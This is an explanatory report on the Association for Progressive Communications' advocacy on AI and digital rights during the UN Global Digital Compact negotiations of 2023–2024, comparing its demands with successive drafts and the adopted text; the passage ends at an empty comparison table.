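# The Association for Progressive Communications and the UN Global Digital Compact: its advocacy on AI and digital rights

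## The Global Digital Compact and the Association for Progressive Communications

The Global Digital Compact (the Compact) is a non-binding agreement among United Nations (UN) member states on how to cooperate over digital technology, including the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). World leaders adopted it in New York on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. The UN's *Global Digital Compact* page describes it as the first comprehensive global framework of its kind. Governments negotiated the wording, while companies, engineers, academics and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) tried to influence it from outside. One of those NGOs was the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of activists and organisations with many members in the Global South (Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific).

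### APC and its stake in the Compact

APC grew out of the computer networks that activists ran in the 1980s. According to its own history, GreenNet in the United Kingdom and the Institute for Global Communications in the United States began sharing electronic conference material in 1987. Networks in Sweden, Canada, Brazil, Nicaragua and Australia had joined the exchange by late 1989, and in May 1990 the seven founded APC to coordinate it. In 1995 the UN granted APC consultative status, a formal standing for NGOs. In its *Input to the Global Digital Compact* (April 2023), APC reported more than 60 members, activity in 74 countries and more than 50 staff. It now lists 73 member organisations and has its principal office in South Africa.

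Much of this work happens outside the UN. Colnodo, a Colombian member, works with community networks, which are internet connections that rural residents build and run themselves. APC also describes itself as a feminist organisation, and in the Compact talks it demanded that human rights and gender equality be at the core of every theme in the text.

APC's interest in the Compact goes back to an earlier UN process, the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. WSIS set the first shared principles for digital policy and a list of "action lines" for applying them. Its twenty-year review (WSIS+20) was due in 2025. WSIS also led to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting where governments and anyone else can discuss internet policy but make no decisions.

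APC has a large stake in both. Betancourt and Esterhuysen (2024), in *Twenty years in the implementation of outcomes of the World Summit*, recount that APC sat on the working group that dealt with internet governance between the two summits, where it helped to conceive the IGF with academic colleagues. A former APC director later chaired the IGF's advisory group. Betancourt and Esterhuysen both work for APC, so this is the network's own estimate of its influence. They also report that APC, which at first facilitated the action line on law and regulation jointly with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), gave up the role after a few years because it lacked the money and staff to keep attending meetings. They write that APC would probably have stayed if it could have attended online.

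For a network with that history, the Compact was both an opportunity and a risk. In February 2023, Valeria Betancourt, who led APC's policy work, told the diplomats in charge that the Compact could strengthen the IGF's mandate and narrow the gap between forums for discussion and those where governments make decisions (APC, 2023). The risk was that states would build a second set of digital institutions alongside WSIS, on terms less open to NGOs. By May 2024, APC was urging governments to use the WSIS review to carry out the Compact and not to endanger what earlier processes had won on gender equality and human rights (*Key messages from the Association for Progressive Communications*, 2024).

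### From a multistakeholder idea to a multilateral text

Debates about the Compact often turn to whether its process was *multistakeholder* or *multilateral*. In a multistakeholder process, governments, companies, civil society, engineers and academics all take part, as at the IGF. In a multilateral process, only states negotiate and decide. The Compact began closer to the multistakeholder model and finished as a multilateral process.

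Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* traces the idea of a compact to a 2019 report from a UN panel on digital cooperation and the Secretary-General's 2020 "roadmap". The Secretary-General formally proposed the compact in his 2021 report, *Our Common Agenda*, which set out a process in which the UN, governments, the private sector and civil society would prepare an agreement for a Summit of the Future. ITU's *Digital cooperation is key to Our Common Agenda* describes the intended compact as an understanding between states, companies and civil society, which would have made NGOs something like parties to it.

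The General Assembly then negotiated the Compact in its usual way, with consultations alongside. In October 2022 the Assembly's President appointed the ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden as co-facilitators, who chair the talks and prepare the drafts. Zambia replaced Rwanda a year later, and Sweden stayed throughout. In their letter of December 2023, reproduced in ITU's *Global Digital Compact Co-Facilitators Letter on 15 December* (2024), the Swedish and Zambian ambassadors promised open and inclusive consultations. They added that the Compact would become part of the Pact "if intergovernmentally agreed", which left the final decision to governments.

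A July 2024 draft nevertheless invited all stakeholders to endorse the finished Compact. In Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), APC and other groups asked how they could endorse "a text that has been negotiated only among States". There was no good answer to this fair question in the drafts.

### Where an NGO could speak, write or only watch

NGOs had the most opportunity to contribute in 2023. The office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology in New York (the Tech Envoy's office, later renamed the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies) accepted written submissions from anyone until 30 April. The co-facilitators also held open consultations and eight single-theme "deep-dives", where NGOs could ask to speak in person or online. APC contributed both in writing and through these meetings.

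On 2 May 2023, the co-facilitators cut the remaining deep-dives from six hours to three because the first three sessions had finished early. The session on human rights online took place on 8 May. APC and 34 other signatories described it in a letter to the co-facilitators, which appears in ARTICLE 19's *UN: Civil society voices vital in the Global Digital Compact process* (2023). They wrote that NGOs had mostly spoken in the last part of the earlier meetings, often around the four-hour mark, so the shorter meeting removed the time when they usually spoke. Some groups with confirmed slots never spoke, and the chair cut others off after three minutes. The signatories accepted that the co-facilitators had a practical reason for the change, but asked for clear criteria on the order of speakers, a reserved portion of each session and publication of all written statements. A three-hour session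 on AI followed on the morning of 25 May.

In 2024 the co-facilitators separated the two groups, with states speaking on one day and everyone else on the next. Each group could listen to the other. Written comments on a short outline of the Compact closed on 8 March. The readings that followed, in which delegations go through a draft section by section, were for states. NGOs instead had virtual meetings with the co-facilitators. The UN's calendar lists four between April and August, totalling six and a half hours.

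| Period | Among states | Open to an NGO |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2023 | Informal consultations and eight deep-dives | Ask to speak, in person or online; submit text until 30 April |
| February to March 2024 | Consultations on the outline | Speak on 13 February and 1 March; watch the states' sessions; submit text until 8 March |
| April to June 2024 | Readings of the zero draft (1 April) and Rev. 1 (15 May); Rev. 2 follows on 26 June | Read the drafts; join virtual sessions on 24 April, 21 May and 21 June |
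| July to September 2024 | Silence procedure on Rev. 3, further redrafting, adoption | Join one virtual session on 22 August; lobby delegations |

The co-facilitators had planned to finish the third reading by 16 May, but IISD (2024) reported that delegations did not hold the first reading until 2 and 3 May and were still meeting in late June. The second revision, the UN's *Global Digital Compact* (2024) of 26 June, was the latest public draft when the process reached its most closed stage.

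That stage was the *silence procedure*, under which a draft counts as agreed unless a state objects before a deadline. An objection "breaks silence" and sends the text back for more consultation. According to Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024), the General Assembly first used the method during the COVID-19 pandemic. The co-facilitators circulated the third revision to governments on 12 July 2024 and set a deadline of 16 July. The Global Radar blog post *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024) names the European Union, the G77 group of developing countries, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand among those that objected. Global Radar is a personal blog, which is weak support for the exact list. It is well established that silence was broken, however, because APC and its allies also report it, as does the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global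 Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024), which says more than ten states objected.

Only a delegation can break silence, so an NGO had to persuade one to do so, and had to argue about a text that the UN had not published. The July brief complains that the text was unpublished but quotes the third revision paragraph by paragraph, so its signatories had evidently obtained a copy some other way. Organisations with good contacts in New York could do that, but smaller ones probably could not. The fourth revision became public only as an unofficial copy. The DNS Research Federation dates this to 28 August, six days after the last session for stakeholders.

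### Why New York worried them

Many UN bodies that deal with digital policy and rights are in Geneva, including the ITU and the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR). The UN commission that reviews progress on WSIS also meets there. The General Assembly and the Tech Envoy's office are in New York. In the July brief, APC and its co-signatories argued that moving digital policy to New York would make it harder for them to participate, because the UN restricts civil society's access to its headquarters there, and that groups and governments from the South would lose most. The Internet Society worried that new multilateral bodies would strain small and under-resourced participants, including governments.

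*A New Era In Digital Governance* (Wainaina and Marani, 2024), however, notes that nearly 30 UN-related bodies already work on digital matters. It welcomes a follow-up role for the General Assembly, where every country has a seat, and a new office to coordinate the UN system. One central forum may well be an improvement for governments that cannot follow all of these bodies, but NGOs gain less from it because they have no seat in the Assembly.

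The city where a meeting is held may also matter less than the rules about who can speak. APC's experience with the WSIS action line suggests that online access can make up for some of the distance, and the Compact's consultations allowed online participation from the beginning. NGOs still lost their speaking time in May 2023, because the co-facilitators had shortened the meeting and governments, UN agencies and companies had used the time that remained.

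### What "non-binding" means

On the day of adoption, Russia proposed adding a paragraph to the Pact to bar the UN from intervening in states' domestic affairs. The Republic of the Congo moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. States then adopted the Pact, and the Compact with it, by consensus.

States agreed the Compact by consensus, but it is not a treaty, so they have no legal duty under it and nobody can sue a government solely for ignoring it. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data concedes that critics could say the Pact and its annexes contain many aspirations but few enforceable commitments. It still sees value in a vision that all states have agreed to and that others can remind them of.

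People fought over single words in the Compact because diplomats and NGOs treat wording from one UN text as a precedent for the next. The July brief repeatedly cites earlier resolutions and the 2005 Tunis Agenda to argue against new phrasing. A non-binding text like the Compact can also set up institutions. In it, states called for a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance.

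### The two coalitions

APC did much of its lobbying through two groups of allies. The first centred on the digital-rights organisations Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and Global Partners Digital. This group produced the letter of May 2023 and the brief of July 2024. A smaller set of its members, including APC, wrote Global Partners Digital's *Joint Civil Society Input* on the Pact. The group later organised formally for the WSIS review, and in early 2026 it widened its remit as the Global Digital Rights Coalition, with 23 members.

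The second is the Global Digital Justice Forum, a mainly Southern coalition of development groups, trade unions, feminist networks and corporate watchdogs. IT for Change, an Indian NGO, is its secretariat. The Forum's 2023 *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact* lists fifteen members, and APC is not among them. But APC helped organise a strategy meeting in Penang, Malaysia, in March 2024, according to IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum* page, and in 2025 APC and IT for Change together convened the Forum in Johannesburg.

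The human-rights group wants governments and companies to be held to existing international human rights law, with NGOs present wherever digital policy is made. The Forum gives priority to economic power and wants states to rein in large technology companies and tax them to fund public digital infrastructure in the global South.

These aims overlap, but they conflict on multistakeholderism. In its 2023 submission, the Forum told the UN to reject the "equal footing" model because, it argued, the model had given big technology companies an illegitimate role in policymaking. In its own submission that month, APC wrote of safeguarding multistakeholderism. Their positions are closer than this suggests, because the Forum also demands a central role for civil society, and by 2024 APC was itself writing about power imbalances and conflicts of interest in multistakeholder practice. They also differ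 on rights, with the Forum asking for a new class of data rights and APC mostly wanting states to apply existing law.

Betancourt and Esterhuysen describe a similar dispute at WSIS between campaigners for new communication rights and those who thought it safer to affirm existing ones. APC responded with an Internet Rights Charter, which interpreted existing human rights for the internet. Betancourt and Esterhuysen credit the charter with bringing the two camps to a compromise. In the Compact talks, APC signed texts with both sides, so a joint paper is weaker evidence of its priorities than a submission it wrote alone.

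## What APC asked for on AI and digital rights, April 2023 to May 2024

In April 2023, APC sent the Tech Envoy's office its own input and two joint submissions, one on gender and one on the environment. The submission on gender contains almost all of APC's requests on AI. APC's own input is mostly about the internet, with sections on connectivity, data protection, human rights online, discriminatory or misleading content, and the environment.

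The connectivity section has some of the most concrete demands. APC asked governments to offer community networks simple, affordable licences and access to universal service funds, which many countries use to pay for connections in places that commercial operators neglect. On data, it called for an immediate moratorium on the sale, export and use of spyware until human rights safeguards were in place. On harmful content, it asked governments to regulate how companies operate rather than what users post. Under this approach, a law could require a platform to publish its rules and hear appeals, for example, but not to filter posts in advance, which APC considers a form of censorship.

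The Tech Envoy's office listed the regulation of AI among the themes of the consultation, but APC's input has no section on it and mentions AI mainly as a coming source of disinformation. APC explained that it was covering only some of the themes and that the joint submissions went into more detail. It may also have left out AI regulation because of its general view, set out in an undated statement on the Compact, that regulation should focus on the behaviour of people who abuse technology and not on the technology itself. By May 2024 APC had moved some way from this view and was suggesting licences for AI and a halt to the riskiest development.

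### The AI demands in the gender submission

The joint submission on gender came out of a consultation that APC and the UN's reproductive health agency, UNFPA, held in New York on 14 March 2023. Participants included Access Now, Amnesty Tech and the Web Foundation. The footnotes credit several of the AI demands to the Alliance for Universal Digital Rights (AUDRi), so those demands did not originate with APC.

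In a hypothetical case, a welfare agency buys software that scores claimants for fraud risk, and the software stops a woman's payments because her working hours and address keep changing.

She suspects sex discrimination. Normally she would need some evidence of it, which is hard to get when the agency and its supplier hold the data and the code. The submission proposes a *presumption of algorithmic bias*. The agency would have to show that its software was not biased, which would give it a reason to test for bias before anyone complained. However, the submission does not specify what would count as adequate proof. This is a problem because statistical tests of fairness can conflict, and the agency could pick one that its software passes. For example, if the rate of overpayment differs between men and women, an imperfect system generally cannot have both equal error rates for the two groups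 and flags that are equally reliable for each.

The groups also wanted to bar courts and public authorities from making decisions that significantly affect a person based solely on automated profiling. Stopping someone's benefits is clearly such a decision, so an official would have to make it. But the word "solely" makes the rule easy to evade. An official who approves every recommendation within seconds arguably complies, and the submission includes no standard for how carefully the official must consider each one. The rule also doesn't cover private decisions, such as a bank's refusal to lend.

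The groups wanted a *human rights impact assessment* before any algorithmic decision-making system went on the market. Such an assessment studies how a technology may affect people's rights, both before and during its use. In the welfare case, assessors might find that the software treats irregular hours as a sign of fraud and that mothers work irregular hours more often than other claimants. The supplier could then fix the problem before the agency cut anyone's payments, which would also protect people who never appeal. The submission does not specify who should do the assessment or whether a bad result would block the sale.

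The groups made two further demands in less detail. They called for algorithmic audits, in which someone examines a system's inputs and outputs for gender bias. An auditor could, for instance, submit identical claims under a man's and a woman's name and compare the scores. The groups also wanted "no-go areas" for AI to be clearly defined, but they did not list any.

In the submission, APC also demands that nobody have to give up their privacy to receive social protection or need internet access to obtain essential services.

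### Thick data

One unusual demand was that developers train AI on "thick data" rather than big data. *Thick data* is ethnographers' term for detailed qualitative material, such as interviews and long observation, that helps explain why people act as they do. Big data can reveal a pattern in millions of records without explaining it. A benefits agency's records might show that claimants who move house often are more likely to receive overpayments, while interviews might show that some of them are escaping violent partners. The groups wanted AI to support this kind of diagnosis and analysis, and objected to using it to make predictions from correlations.

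Taken literally, this would rule out most modern AI. Large language models learn from trillions of words, and their abilities depend heavily on that volume. No research team could collect nearly that much through interviews. The submission's own definition of AI includes systems that learn from "large amounts of data". Thick data from a small set of interviews can also be as unrepresentative as a large dataset, and detailed accounts from survivors of abuse are very dangerous if they leak, as the groups warn in their section on data protection.

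Qualitative research can help developers decide what a system should measure, adapt an existing model to a narrow task, or find out how its errors affect people. A demand based on these uses would have been more defensible, but APC repeated its original demand almost word for word in May 2024.

### From precaution to bans

APC's *Joint Submission to the Global Digital Compact on Earth Justice* (2023) relies on the *precautionary principle*. Under this principle, which states agreed to in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. APC and its partners wanted governments to apply it to digitalisation through binding rules. They also wanted impact assessments to cover the whole life of a device, from mining to disposal, and to involve the communities affected. The submission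 is about digital technology in general, but APC later applied the principle to AI.

Later in 2023, APC helped to draft ten principles for a feminist Compact, which appear in AUDRi's *The Feminist Principles for Including Gender in the GDC* (2023). They are more forceful than the April submission about stopping harmful systems. They call for a ban on surveillance applications that cannot operate in line with human rights law, and for moratoriums on the sale and use of high-risk AI until adequate safeguards exist. They keep impact assessments but drop thick data, the presumption of bias and the rule on automated decisions. These cuts probably made the document easier to use in lobbying, but they removed the demands that would have helped an individual claimant most.

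APC next joined Global Partners Digital, Access Now, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and Derechos Digitales in the *Joint Civil Society Input Pact for the Future*, which ECNL's notice *Pact for the Future* (2023) dates to 29 December 2023. The five groups asked states to regulate AI at every stage of its life cycle, in both public and private hands. They opposed any exemption for immigration, national security, counter-terrorism or intelligence, and wanted the rules to bind the police and other state agencies. They reasoned that AI arguably poses the greatest threats to human rights in these areas. A person refused entry at a border is also likely to have fewer ways to challenge a decision than a welfare claimant.

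This time they named uses that states should prohibit. The minimum list was:

- AI that uses biometrics to identify, categorise or infer sexual orientation, gender, other protected characteristics or emotions, particularly where it can lead to mass surveillance
- AI for social scoring, where an authority or company rates people on their behaviour

The biometric ban clearly covers software that guesses from someone's face whether they are gay or angry. It is less clear whether it covers ordinary facial recognition, in which police match faces in a crowd to named suspects, because this identifies a person rather than a characteristic. The list is only a minimum, but a government could use this ambiguity as a loophole.

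The five groups also wanted regulators to have enforcement powers and people to be able to seek redress individually or collectively. With collective redress, the welfare claimant could join thousands of women in a single case if the software had wrongly flagged them all.

### The first General Assembly resolution on AI

States agreed to some of this in March 2024. The UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), was led by the United States and passed without a vote on 21 March. In paragraph 5, states called on each other to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights.

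APC and eight other organisations responded on 10 April with a joint statement, Derechos Digitales' *Finding the good in the first UN General Assembly resolution*. They strongly commended paragraph 5 and urged governments to include it in the Compact, whose zero draft had just been released. The paragraph leaves each government to judge whether its own systems comply. The organisations also wanted states to go further and ban specific technologies, including emotion recognition and gender detection.

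The nine groups objected mainly to the resolution's scope, which the UN General Assembly limited to AI "in the non-military domain". They argued that blanket exemptions for security and the military are inconsistent with international law, that safety matters at least as much in military uses, and that nobody has set a standard for separating military from non-military AI when the same system can serve both purposes. They cited the European Union's AI Act, where in their view exemptions for police, border and security authorities had created dangerous loopholes.

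The groups also complained that states had offered "stronger partnerships" to close the digital divide instead of the funding they wanted, and had weakened the language on participation. They criticized states for treating AI as a remedy for problems such as climate change, where they saw a lack of political will as the real obstacle.

The resolution would not have done much for the welfare claimant. In paragraph 6, states encouraged one another "where appropriate" to promote impact assessments and human oversight. Review of automated decisions is only one example of such oversight, and human alternatives or effective redress are other options. The resolution includes no presumption of bias and is not binding. The nine groups acknowledged this, but valued the resolution as a unanimous text that governments could build on.

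### APC's advice to the UN's AI advisory body

The Secretary-General had meanwhile appointed an expert group, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, to recommend how the world should govern AI. According to the United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), the group published an interim report on 21 December 2023 that proposed seven functions for international governance, ranging from scanning for risks to enforcing norms. APC replied in May 2024 with its own *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which has the same title as the interim report. This response is APC's fullest statement on AI from the period, and APC wrote it alone.

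APC welcomed the interim report's balance between AI's benefits and risks, but *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for “AI” hype* (2024), by another NGO, AlgorithmWatch, calls it a false balance. APC was much tougher on companies. People in the industry often speak of aligning safety with profit, and APC answered that safety must take precedence, so a company would have to accept a delay or a loss when the two conflict.

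It then applied the precautionary principle to AI. It argued that some risks are unacceptable, so mitigation cannot be the only response, and that "risky development beyond a pre-defined threshold should be halted". It also suggested managing risk through licensing and impact assessments. The argument for a threshold is that regulators may not have proof of a serious harm until it is too late to prevent it. A rule agreed in advance also gives a company less room to negotiate after it has invested in development. But a halt has drawbacks, including the loss of benefits that APC expects from AI, such as better access for people whom existing technology excludes. The precautionary principle does not specify how much benefit to give up for a given gain in safety.

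APC did not say what the threshold should measure. Regulators could measure the computing power used for training, which is fairly easy to do and would catch the largest general-purpose models. They could test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to make a weapon. Or they could look at the effect on people's rights. The invented welfare software might be a small statistical model that runs on an office computer, so it would not meet either of the first two thresholds, yet it could leave thousands of people without an income. APC's concerns cover both large general-purpose models and small systems like this one, and no single threshold is likely to work for both.

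In the same feedback, APC observed that the most advanced AI systems depend on a huge concentration of data, computing capacity and money, and asked the advisory body to name specific measures against the risks. Research ICT Africa's *RIA provides feedback on the UN’s interim report on AI governance* (2024) raises a similar concern about concentrated control of AI. APC's proposals included open-source development, public funding for women's access to AI infrastructure, and new mandates for international financial institutions to help developing countries build their own capabilities. These would widen access, but they probably would not do much to reduce the lead of companies that can spend billions on computing.

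APC wanted "built-in mechanisms" so that civil society participation would be more than a high-level goal, but it did not describe any, such as reserved seats or a right to see drafts. This was a missed opportunity, given how easily NGOs had lost their speaking time in the Compact consultations.

Finally, APC had doubts about a new UN body for AI. It agreed that a dedicated body could be useful and that the UN would be a suitable home for it, but worried about bureaucracy and tight budgets. It argued that existing bodies often fall short because governments give them too little money and political support, and that a new body would not solve this. It suggested that, with better coordination, existing bodies could possibly take over some of the work. Lynch (2024), in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, reported that the US government, in a confidential paper, had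 similarly questioned the need for new UN institutions on AI.

### Could existing agencies do the work?

APC wanted international institutions to anticipate developments, harmonise rules, spread the benefits of AI, decentralise knowledge and power, and respond to risks, if necessary by halting AI development. More than 40 UN entities examined what the UN system could already offer in the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024). Those entities had an obvious interest in finding existing agencies adequate, so the limits they concede are especially credible.

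Much of APC's list looks feasible. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is a working model for scientific assessment. ITU develops technical standards for AI, and UNESCO has a recommendation on AI ethics. The UN Development Programme already helps governments assess how ready they are for AI. Built-in participation also has precedents. Unions and employers take part on an equal footing when the International Labour Organization develops labour standards, and civil society has a permanent seat on the board of Gavi, the vaccine alliance.

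Licensing is harder. The closest model is probably the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Its council adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote, and states must follow them unless they register disapproval or notify ICAO of a difference. Governments then write the standards into national law. ICAO can't enforce its standards, but states widely follow them. In a similar system for AI, a UN agency would set the criteria and national regulators would issue the licences. This would fit APC's preference for existing bodies, but a right to opt out would be a bigger problem than in aviation, because a few countries host most of the leading AI companies and a single opt-out could exempt a large part of the industry. ITU is no stronger, since its standards are voluntary unless national law or the international radio regulations require compliance.

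People often look to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for halting AI development. The IAEA reports breaches of nuclear safeguards to the Security Council, which can enforce the safeguards. But the United States and China, home to the leading AI developers, can each veto the Council's decisions. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination also notes that AI systems are more diffuse than aircraft or fissile material, and that some are open-source. Once a developer has published a model, others can copy it, and an order to stop development will not remove those copies. Countries also still disagree on safety thresholds, which they would have to settle for APC's proposal to work.

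Two of APC's regular allies, Global Partners Digital and ECNL, published a study of possible models that April. In *AI Global Governance*, Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024) assessed seventeen mechanisms, one of which was still a proposal. They criticised the IAEA for promoting nuclear energy while acting as its watchdog, and for its slow response to the Fukushima disaster. APC similarly insisted that a body responsible for AI compliance should not focus on promoting the technology.

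Canales and colleagues also concluded that reporting alone is unlikely to produce accountability. This weakens the case for relying on the UN's human rights reviews, which depend on dialogue with the governments under review. They thought enforcement would need agreed norms, a review process open to all stakeholders, penalties and redress. They recommended starting with research, risk monitoring and coordination, because states were not yet close enough to agreement on the rest. United Nations University researchers likewise found that no existing institution could be "copy-pasted" to deal with the most advanced AI.

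Existing agencies could do much of what APC wanted, but none had the power in 2024 to license an AI system or halt its development. Giving the job to one of them might avoid some bureaucracy, but governments would still have to negotiate the new powers and pay for the staff to use them.

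## The final drafts and APC's judgement of the adopted text, June to December 2024

In mid-2024, while states were still redrafting the Compact, APC published a list of what it did and did not want in it. The list is undated, but most likely comes from June or early July. It cites multistakeholder guidelines that came out of a São Paulo meeting in April 2024, and it objects to an AI fund that was no longer in the draft of 11 July. Its page number on APC's website, 40226, is also lower than that of the joint brief of 19 July, which is 40255 according to a link that McKnight (2024) posted to a mailing list that day.

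### What APC wanted

Most of the list is about who should follow up on the Compact. APC wanted existing institutions to do this, with the four UN agencies that lead on WSIS (ITU, UNESCO, the trade body UNCTAD and the UN Development Programme) coordinating the work. Anyone could monitor progress at the IGF and the WSIS Forum, while governments reviewed it in the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, with more civil society taking part. APC warned that duplicate processes would burden everyone and leave fewer resources for participating in each. It also opposed moving the centre of digital policy from Geneva to New York.

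On AI, the list is milder than the licences and halts that APC had suggested to the UN's advisory body in May. Precaution now meant requiring companies to assess how their technology affects human rights and the environment at every stage of innovation. Perhaps APC judged that states would not accept more.

APC also complained that the draft put large technology companies on the same level as states, and called on those companies to act without explicitly calling on civil society or engineers. This is only partly fair, because in the second revision, dated 26 June, states invited civil society and engineers to help carry out the Compact. The paragraphs addressed to companies alone mostly ask them to behave better, for example by publishing auditable reports and giving researchers access to data. Still, a company with specific tasks has a much stronger claim to take part when officials discuss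 those tasks than an NGO with only a general invitation.

### The dispute over an AI fund

APC's opposition to a new AI fund for developing countries is more surprising, because so many of its members are in the Global South. It explained its position in half a sentence, saying the real priority was "establishing baseline digital equality".

The first revision, the UN's May draft, describes the fund most fully. The Secretary-General would launch it in 2025 with 100 million US dollars in voluntary contributions from governments, companies and philanthropists. It would pay for training in AI skills, computing capacity and good datasets, and would promote uses of AI that serve the UN's development goals. According to Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact*, states had been interested in the idea in April but wanted to know what it would add and cost. The June draft kept the fund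 without the amount. The third revision, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), no longer included the fund. Instead, states would only encourage investment, "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy", and invite the Secretary-General to develop financing options.

The case for the fund is that developing countries will otherwise have to rely on AI that others build and own. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, was still making this case two years later. Its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) calls for the fund to finance AI infrastructure and for developing countries to control how others mine their national data. Supporters could add that the gap in computing capacity will keep growing if poorer countries have to wait until everyone is online.

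Some Southern campaigners wanted public money for digital infrastructure more generally. Bot Populi's *Global Digital Compact back sliding to a failed free market playbook* lists this among its "non-negotiables" and suggests funding it through aid and a digital development tax. This money could pay for rural connections as well as data centres, so the proposal is closer to APC's priority.

APC had a point, since most AI services are useless to the 2.6 billion people whom states counted as lacking internet access. But the fund was too small to compete much with spending on connectivity. Its 100 million dollars would have come to about four cents for each of those people. Removing it did not help them either. In the June draft, states aimed for basic broadband to cost less than 2 percent of the average income of the poorest 40 percent of each country's population. In the July draft, they replaced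 this target with prices "accessible to the widest section of the population", a goal that no one can measure.

APC supported some AI funding for the South. In May it had proposed that international financial institutions help developing countries build their own AI capabilities. It objected to a separate new fund, though one that reserved a share for connectivity might have satisfied both sides.

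### The brief of 19 July

*Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024), by DENIC, which runs Germany's .de domain, adds Russia to the states that broke silence on the third revision. The draft therefore had opponents on nearly every side. Derechos Digitales, APC and 35 other signatories issued their joint brief three days after the deadline.

The signatories began with human rights. In the paragraph on surveillance and encryption, states promised only that their laws would comply with "international law". The signatories wanted the text to say "international human rights law", and they wanted states to commit to refraining from mass surveillance. The shorter phrase does not cancel any duty, since international law includes human rights law. But human rights law sets specific tests, such as whether surveillance is necessary and proportionate, and a government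 can more easily avoid these tests if the text does not mention them.

The signatories also objected that the only reference to "gender equality" in the AI objective had disappeared. In the May draft, states had called for AI standards that uphold "safety, reliability, sustainability, gender equality and human rights". The June draft has the same list without gender equality, so the deletion came before the third revision. The signatories also regretted the loss of a reference to preventing gender-based violence committed through technology. States had dropped the word "prevent" but still promised to "counter and eliminate" such violence.

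Their complaint about the AI life cycle was weaker. They wanted human rights obligations to apply at every stage listed in the General Assembly's AI resolution of March 2024. This is a sensible demand, since engineers decide when they design the software whether, for instance, to treat irregular working hours as a sign of fraud. But one of the general principles in the third revision already listed the same eleven stages, from "pre-design" to decommissioning. Some later paragraphs mention only "use", which is a small inconsistency.

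The more serious gap was that states did not commit to stop using technologies that are incompatible with human rights or pose undue risks to them. The signatories wanted this commitment from both states and companies. In March, states had called on one another to stop using AI of this kind, so the absence of the commitment in July was a step back.

The signatories objected to the invitation to endorse the Compact and argued that states had not provided for meaningful consultation on the design of the new bodies. They did not acknowledge one improvement in the July draft, which said the global dialogue on AI would involve "governments and all relevant stakeholders". In the June draft, the dialogue would bring together member states, and others could only contribute inputs.

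The brief also overlooks a setback in the third revision, which limited the whole Compact to "the non-military domain". APC and eight other groups had strongly criticised this limit in the March resolution.

### The Forum's reply to the engineers

In July, more than 30 internet engineers, including Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee, wrote to the UN with a different worry about the talks. According to Lynch (2024), in *Who will control the internet?*, they warned of something like a hostile takeover of the internet by governments.

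In August the Global Digital Justice Forum replied that talk of a government takeover "may be both misplaced and alarmist". It said that states had promised in the draft to work with civil society, companies and engineers, and that the proposals on internet, data and AI governance followed WSIS principles. It argued that governments have a duty to secure people's access to the digital economy because the market has failed to do so. It called the engineers' picture of a "bottom-up, collaborative and inclusive" internet an aspiration, since internet governance had never been fully inclusive and a few large platforms now dominate. The Forum also wrote that half the world was still offline, which was an overstatement, since the draft's figure of 2.6 billion people is about a third of the world's population.

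APC published the reply on its website, but the reply is written in the name of the whole Forum and lists no signatories, so it is not evidence that APC signed it or agreed with every line.

The reply is hard to reconcile with the July brief, which APC did sign. The brief's signatories were "deeply concerned" about the "centralisation and nationalisation of Internet governance through existing State structures". They also feared that states could use new wording, such as a "reliable" internet, to justify more intervention. The engineers had similar fears. The draft's promises of cooperation reassured the Forum, but the brief's signatories, reading the same draft, found too little actual consultation in it.

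Both camps wanted deeper consultation, relied on WSIS and distrusted large technology companies. The signatories also argued that centralisation by states risked favouring the private sector. The camps disagreed over whether governments could be trusted to restrain companies without open processes for scrutinising those governments. APC seems to have believed both that governments must act and that they need scrutiny, which is consistent but hard to express in a short statement. The two camps also kept working together. APC joined IT for Change, Derechos Digitales, UN Women and others in inviting NGOs to a meeting, around the time of the Summit, on the final text and how to implement it.

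### What states adopted on AI

The final text of the Compact is in the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024). The Compact's main AI provisions are about new institutions and money.

States committed to establish a multidisciplinary Independent International Scientific Panel on AI within the UN, with balanced geographic representation. The panel is to promote scientific understanding through evidence-based assessments of AI's impacts, risks and opportunities, drawing on existing initiatives and research networks. The May draft also included a role for the panel in helping to develop AI definitions and measures to reduce risks, but states dropped this.

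States also committed to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance within the UN, involving governments and all relevant stakeholders. It would take place alongside existing UN conferences and meetings. This partly answers APC's worry about duplication, because delegates would not have to travel to a separate event. Governments would negotiate the details of both bodies later, in consultation with other stakeholders. Two co-facilitators, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, would lead the talks.

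States encouraged more investment in AI capacity-building, particularly from companies and philanthropists. They asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options that would take into account the High-level Advisory Body's recommendation of a global AI fund. This made the fund that APC had opposed a possibility again. The Secretary-General presented the options in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

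The table compares six of APC's demands with the adopted text.

| What APC wanted | What states adopted | Result |
|---|---|---|
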